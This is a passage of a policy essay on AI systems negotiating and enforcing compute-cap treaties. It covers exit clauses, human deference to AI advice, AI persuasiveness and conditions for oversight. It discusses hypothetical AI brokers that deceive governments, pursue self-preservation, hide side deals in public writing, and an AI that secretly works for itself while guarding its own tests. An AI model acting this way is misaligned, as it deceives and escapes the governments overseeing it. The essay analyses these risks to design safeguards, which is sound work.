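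Most arms control treaties therefore have an exit clause. Finke compared several agreements, including these:

| Treaty | Notice required | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | 2 years | Japan gave notice in 1934 |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | 3 months | No state has withdrawn |
| START, on nuclear weapons (1991) | 6 months | Later treaties replaced it |
| Paris Agreement on climate (2015) | 1 year, after the first 3 years | The United States has withdrawn twice |

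Finke recommends a five-year treaty capping the computing power of training runs. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and damage to society. If the parties couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it. A state could leave earlier because of extraordinary events if it gave four months' notice.

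The four-month figure is based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. If a country outside the treaty suddenly acquired enough chips to catch up, the signatories would have about four months before it could use them. Finke would omit the exit clause if no outsider could build frontier AI. States have disputed such clauses before, and many governments still don't recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003.

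The five-year limit has a weakness, because a side that expects to win a renewed race could reject every proposed condition and let the treaty end by refusing to extend it. Finke also expects that developers who think the treaty won't be renewed will use its last months to prepare for faster work.

Leaving a treaty can also be much easier than joining one. The United States needs up to 67 senators to approve a treaty, but George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 without asking the Senate. The Constitution doesn't specify who may end a treaty, and China would have to allow for a new president who could withdraw alone.

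An AI enforcer would have to recognise a lawful withdrawal. Under Article 67, the head of state, the head of government or the foreign minister can sign the notice without further proof of authority, so the enforcer could authenticate the signature and start counting the four months. After that, it would have to hand control of the country's chips to a government that may be about to race again. The other government would have a strong reason to want an enforcer that refused to hand them over.

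## Whether leaders and the public would accept, and under what oversight

A government can follow every legal rule on consent and still approve a bad treaty. A deal is accepted when the people entitled to approve it do so. Their acceptance is warranted if they had good reason to believe the deal would leave them better off than no deal. A legislature might reject a sound cap on training runs because an AI system drafted it, or approve a rigged one because the system explained it well.

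Military crews have made both kinds of mistake with much simpler machines. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin's *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) gives the example of the American warship USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 although their combat system had correctly identified it as civilian. In 2003, crews instead relied too heavily on automation. Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) describes two accidents that year in which the automated systems of Patriot air-defence missiles failed and three people died, partly because standard practice favoured the automatic settings.

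### Advice from a machine

Horowitz and Kahn tested how far people defer to an AI in a security decision. Their 9,000 participants came from nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each had a few seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile by the shape of its wings and tail. Participants then received advice that the researchers attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

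People with the least background in AI changed their answers about 20% of the time after advice from an AI, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Changing an answer wasn't always a mistake, since the advice was often right, but the pattern suggests that people with a moderate background are the most easily swayed by AI. Many legislators may belong in that group, since they read about AI in the news but have never built or tested a system.

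Kahn and colleagues later gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. Across all the easier trials with an AI adviser, whether its advice was right or wrong, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% and the comparison group in 9.0%. When the advice was wrong, the researchers estimated the chance of following it at about 8% for cadets and 18% for the comparison group. Cadets also switched answers nearly twice as often when they heard that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, but hearing this made almost no difference to the comparison group.

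Both groups failed to follow correct advice in about 45% of trials. Kahn and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, but that label may be too strong. The number of trials is about what it would be if the researchers had counted every easy round with an AI adviser, so the 45% probably includes people whose first answer was already right and who had no reason to switch.

The cadets' results suggest that training helps people resist bad advice, but the cadets took the test three years after the public did and may differ from the public in other ways. Participants could also check the answer by looking at the picture, while a minister told by an AI that a rival will honour a clause has no comparable way to check.

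### The same terms from an adversary

People also judge a proposal by who made it. They tend to rate it lower when it comes from an adversary, which psychologists call reactive devaluation. Late in the Cold War, Constance Stillinger and her co-workers asked American pedestrians about a plan for drastic cuts in both superpowers' nuclear weapons. When told the plan came from President Ronald Reagan, 90% thought it was even-handed or good for the United States, compared with 80% when told it came from unnamed policy analysts and 44% when told it came from the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev.

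Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002), in *Reactive devaluation of an "Israeli" vs. "Palestinian" peace proposal*, found that Israeli Jews rated a real Israeli peace plan lower if they thought it was Palestinian. People can also devalue proposals from domestic political opponents. Jewish hawks considered a proposal from their own dovish government relatively bad for Israelis and good for Palestinians, while Jewish doves did not.

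The bias doesn't seem to require that people see the other side as a serious threat. *Testing the Hard Case* (Millard and Porter, 2018) found it in people's views of the Iranian nuclear deal, which participants saw as a low-threat matter. Participants' trust in Iran had no significant effect on the strength of the bias. If that result holds more widely, building trust between Washington and Beijing might not be enough to get each public to judge the other country's proposals fairly.

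When two sides bargain over a single price, it is reasonable for each to discount an offer somewhat if it pleases the rival, because that offer is probably worse for its own side. The discount makes less sense when both sides fear the same accident, because a proposal can then be good for both.

Negotiators can also raise approval by changing how they present a deal. Assouline and Trager (2015), in *Topology of a Gordian Knot*, gave a representative sample of Palestinians identical settlement terms and found that approval depended strongly on whether the terms were described as a negotiating defeat for Israel. An AI mediator could exploit this by telling each public that the other side had lost, but the two accounts would contradict each other, and either public might find out from the other's news coverage.

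Better terms don't always help either. In other experiments with Palestinians and Israelis, offering material incentives increased violent opposition to compromise over issues people held sacred. Trading tariffs for inspections, as in the earlier example of bargaining at home, might work for most questions about computer chips. But the same trade could look like a bribe if citizens came to see control over AI as a matter of national honour.

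### What an AI author would change

If both publics considered an AI mediator neutral, they might receive its proposal as people received the one from unnamed analysts in Stillinger's study, which won 36 percentage points more approval than when it was attributed to Gorbachev. But few people in the United States or China would consider the other country's model neutral. If each side sends its own AI delegate, opponents in each country can attribute the text the delegates write together to the foreign one.

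People can react to an automated mediator's conduct as well as its label. Zancanaro, Stock and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating an Automated Mediator for Joint Narratives in a Conflict Situation*, asked 48 pairs of Hebrew- and Arabic-speaking students to compose an illustrated story about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Some pairs had a trained human mediator, and others had a simple program that prompted them to express their disagreements and then look for a resolution. The two mediators were about equally effective, though students rated the program as slightly less trustworthy. The students didn't know which kind they had, so the label can't explain the lower rating.

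*The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) comes closer to measuring the effect of the AI label itself. Its 2,234 participants, all recruited in the United States, bargained in groups of three over 12 points. Any two players could agree on a split and leave the third with nothing. The screen labelled each opponent as human or AI, but all the players were human.

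In mixed groups, players labelled as AI earned about 18% less per round. Others left them out of agreements slightly more often, but most of the gap came from worse terms in the agreements that included them. Human-labelled players who faced one opponent of each kind first offered 3.3 points to the one labelled human and 2.4 to the one labelled AI. The penalty barely changed when the instructions described the AI as acting for a person, although the result does not rule out a modest difference.

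A government that sends an AI to bargain with human diplomats might therefore get worse terms than a human envoy would, and its legislature would have less reason to approve them. Most of the penalty may disappear if every side sends an AI, since groups in which everyone was labeled as AI earned only about 5% less than all-human groups.

Godazgar and colleagues measured what people offer to an AI, but no published experiment appears to have tested whether legislators or voters would ratify a treaty that an AI negotiated. A researcher could test this by showing people the same cap on training runs and varying only its stated author: their own diplomats, the rival's diplomats, either side's AI, or an AI chosen by both sides.

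Heads of government may be harder to convince than the public. Xi's insistence on human control of AI is compatible with an AI adviser but hard to reconcile with an AI enforcer that ignores later orders.

### The case that trust is a small obstacle

The essay *Freeing Thucydides* argues that human trust won't be much of an obstacle once AI systems are powerful enough. By then, armed forces and economies will depend on them. Leaders will already rely on the systems that propose a settlement to do critical work, and the systems will explain why the deal is better than the alternative. Leaders also don't need complete trust, as long as they prefer the deal to a pre-emptive war or to falling hopelessly behind within months.

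This prediction of acceptance is plausible. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, both governments sign for roughly these reasons, and almost everyone dies as a result. The essay gives much weaker grounds for thinking that acceptance would be justified.

Past reliability can make people careless. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more errors from over-relying on a machine when it was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A year of running supply depots well also shows little about how an AI would behave when its interests differ from its government's. It has no obvious reason to lie about fuel, but it might have one when negotiating a treaty that could decide whether it keeps running.

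The comparison with the alternative has a similar weakness, because the broker may also be the one describing the alternative. In the earlier example, B should accept a deal if the chance of rigging is below 37.5%. If its AI convinces B's leaders that racing would bring them only 10 instead of 25, that threshold doubles to 75%, even though the AI has said nothing about the treaty.

### When the broker can argue for its own deal

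*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) presents evidence that AI systems are already more persuasive than expert humans, at least in writing. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In most of them, an AI or a human tried to persuade someone of a position on British policy. Elite debaters, including four world champions, raised agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more. After practising for about eight hours against the AI that had beaten them, the debaters still trailed by 4.1 points.

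The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. It answered almost instantly with about 294 words, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. False claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and people who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied.

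An official's approval is weaker evidence that a deal is good when the AI that proposed the deal also argues for it. Suppose half the deals an AI proposes are good, and an official left alone would approve 80% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. An approved deal is then good 73% of the time. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, 48% of people who initially opposed a position supported it after talking to an AI. If the AI argues for every deal and turns the official's refusals into approvals at the same rate, the official approves about 90% of good deals and 64% of bad ones, and an approved deal is good only 58% of the time.

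A human advocate would also make approval a less reliable sign that a deal is good. The human persuaders won over 24 to 34% of opponents, depending on the group, and at those rates an approved deal would be good about 62 to 64% of the time. Most of the lost reliability in the example therefore comes from hearing an advocate with no opponent, and the AI makes it somewhat worse. Officials could reduce the loss by giving critics of the deal an equally capable AI. But Hackenburg and colleagues point out that when both sides use such systems, the companies that supply them gain influence, since they can decide which positions their models will argue for.

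The experiments may overstate the danger to a cabinet or legislature. The participants were talking to strangers about matters where changing their minds had no consequences for them, and nobody told them whether their partner was an AI. A senator would also hear from staff and party colleagues, and would face months of hostile questions. But a broker could talk to a senator every day, and Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test repeated conversations.

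The same skill could help a sound agreement survive reactive devaluation. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) found in experiments with representative American samples that chatbots reduced polarisation over immigration and the war in Ukraine. In one experiment the reduction was 20 percentage points, and the effects lasted for a month. A government might reasonably use such a system to correct false beliefs about a treaty, provided someone other than the broker checks the corrections.

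### Conditions for oversight

The decoy treaty in *AI 2027* is a useful test of oversight because the US and Chinese governments both approved it, but only the US government knew about the secret division of space.

| Condition | Failure it addresses | Main cost | Would it have exposed the decoy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of all contact between the AIs | Secret side deals | The rival learns how each delegate bargains | Probably, if Beijing had also received the American record |
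| Terms that people can read | Approval of clauses nobody understood | Slower drafting and more gaps | No |
| Review by other AI systems and human experts | Mistakes or bias in the broker | Weeks of work, and more readers of secrets | Perhaps |
| Time to deliberate | Pressure and one-sided persuasion | The race continues during the delay | Not by itself |
| Limited mandates | Bargains over unauthorised subjects | Some good trades become impossible | No |
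| Staged, reversible implementation | Flaws that appear after signature | Weaker commitment | Probably not |
| Checks that don't depend on the broker | False reports by the broker | Inspectors see sensitive sites | Perhaps |

**Disclosure** would require the AIs to communicate only through a channel that people from both governments record. Each government could still brief its own AI in private. In the story, the secret offer was in the American record, so an automatic exchange of complete records would have shown it to Beijing. A promise to share records on request would have been useless, because Washington gained from the deception. Even automatic exchange could fail if one government edited its copy, or if the AIs hid their offers in ordinary public writing.

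Releasing the transcripts would take little time, but it would sacrifice some secrecy, since a rival that reads them will know more about how to bargain in the next round. Publishing them during the talks would also let critics attack every tentative concession, so governments might wait until the agreement's text is final before releasing them to legislators.

A requirement for readable terms would limit the agreement's length and include a plain list of what each side must do, what it must stop doing, and what happens if it doesn't comply. This conflicts with using AI to write very long treaties that rule out every trick in advance. Legislators could accept a long technical annex if independent experts certified that it added no new obligations. The decoy agreement would have met this requirement because its public text was presumably clear, but nobody in Beijing could inspect the aims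 of Consensus-1, the AI that would enforce it. A stricter rule would forbid any agreement from giving power to a system whose aims people can't inspect, which would bar every current model from acting as an enforcer.

**Independent review** works only if the reviewers don't share the broker's faults. Pozniak and Sania warn that governments and their allies may all rely on a few suppliers, so that their systems fail together. If two unrelated reviewers each have a 50% chance of finding a hidden flaw, there is a 75% chance that at least one will find it. If both come from the same base model and miss the same things, the chance stays at 50%. Human experts are slower but less likely to make the same mistakes as a model. In the scenario, the two most capable systems wrote the treaty together. A weaker system that neither of them controlled might have noticed that Consensus-1's training didn't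 match its public purpose, but only with access to that training.

**Time to deliberate** helps because persuasion fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A legislature that waited might therefore judge a deal more calmly, as long as the broker wasn't arguing for it the whole time. Delay would have exposed the decoy only if somebody had used the time to investigate. It can also undo the deal, as in the earlier race, where A's promise might stop being credible during a ten-month pause.

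**Limited mandates** would let a delegate discuss only specified issues, such as the size and length of a cap and how inspectors would check it. They rule out some good deals that depend on concessions on other issues. DeepCent-2, China's AI, would have ignored such a mandate because it was officially only an adviser. Limits on the enforcer would have been more useful. If the public treaty had let Consensus-1 report breaches but not control hardware, nothing could have carried out the secret treaty.

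Staged implementation gives people a chance to find mistakes while they can still undo them. But an agreement that either side can easily reverse doesn't solve the commitment problem. Two rivals could keep the obligations binding for a fixed period and make only the AI's role reversible, with human inspectors ready to take over from it. This arrangement wouldn't have caught a deceptive Consensus-1 if it had behaved perfectly until the two countries had replaced most of their chips, after which reversal would no longer have been possible.

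**Checks that don't depend on the broker** include human inspectors, power meters and records kept on machines that no AI manages. These can't establish what goals an AI enforcer is pursuing, but they could have helped earlier in the story, when China tested DeepCent-2, its AI adviser, in data centres that DeepCent-2 was effectively guarding. Tests on separate machines under human guard might have revealed that DeepCent-2 was working for itself, which would have given Beijing reason to doubt anything it recommended.

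These conditions protect people only if they reject deals that don't meet the conditions. A government that fears losing the race within weeks will be tempted to waive those that take a long time to meet, and its estimate of how little time remains may come from the AI broker.

### Ratifying a six-month cap

A modest deal could meet all these conditions at a tolerable cost. Suppose two states, A and B, want to spend six months without any training run above 10<sup>26</sup> operations. In this invented example, ratification might go like this:

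1. In week 1, each government authorises an AI delegate to discuss the size of the cap, its length and the inspections. Officials from both states record everything the delegates send each other.
2. By week 3, the delegates have a twelve-page text. It counts two training runs as one if a developer merges the results.
3. Over the next month, each side gives the text to two AI models from developers with no part in the talks and to a team of human engineers, and asks them to find ways around it. One team notices that the cap covers only runs that start after signature, while B already has a large one under way. The delegates close the gap.
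4. In week 7, the governments sign the text, exchange full records of the talks and give them to the legislators who will vote. Both states apply the cap provisionally from that day.
5. For three weeks, legislators question officials and experts. The delegates may answer only in writing, in at most 100 words, with a source for every factual claim. Opponents of the deal can use equally capable models.
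6. In week 10, each state's legislature or equivalent body votes. The text names both governments as its authors, which makes it slightly harder for opponents to call it the rival's proposal.
7. If both approve, human inspectors continue to count chips and read power meters. AI monitors may call them to a site but may not declare a breach or stop a computer. The cap ends six months after signature unless both sides vote to renew it.

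Provisional application removes most of the disadvantage of slow deliberation, because neither side can get ahead while the legislators debate. It would be much riskier for a deal that was hard to undo, but here the developers would lose only three weeks if either legislature voted no.

The size of the cap also makes cheating fairly difficult. Based on the earlier figures, a secret site would need about 13,000 H100 chips to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in six months. It would draw about 13 megawatts, so satellites would have a good chance of finding it. A state could try to spread the work over thirteen smaller sites, but it would have to keep all of them secret.

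Legislators would still have to estimate the chance that the other side cheats undetected. Suppose each side gains 10 from six months of extra safety work if its rival complies, but loses 20 if the rival trains in secret. The deal is worth approving if the chance of secret training is below one third. One side's delegate puts that chance at 5%, its intelligence service at 15%, and a sceptical legislator at 25%. All three estimates are below one third, so the legislators can approve the deal without deciding whether to trust the delegate.

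A permanent treaty with an AI enforcer might bring a gain of 40 if it works and a loss of 360 if the enforcer turns out to serve somebody else. It would be worth approving only if the chance of that loss is below 10%. Of the same three estimates, only the delegate's 5% is low enough, so A's legislators could approve the treaty only by relying on the estimate of the AI that had negotiated it.
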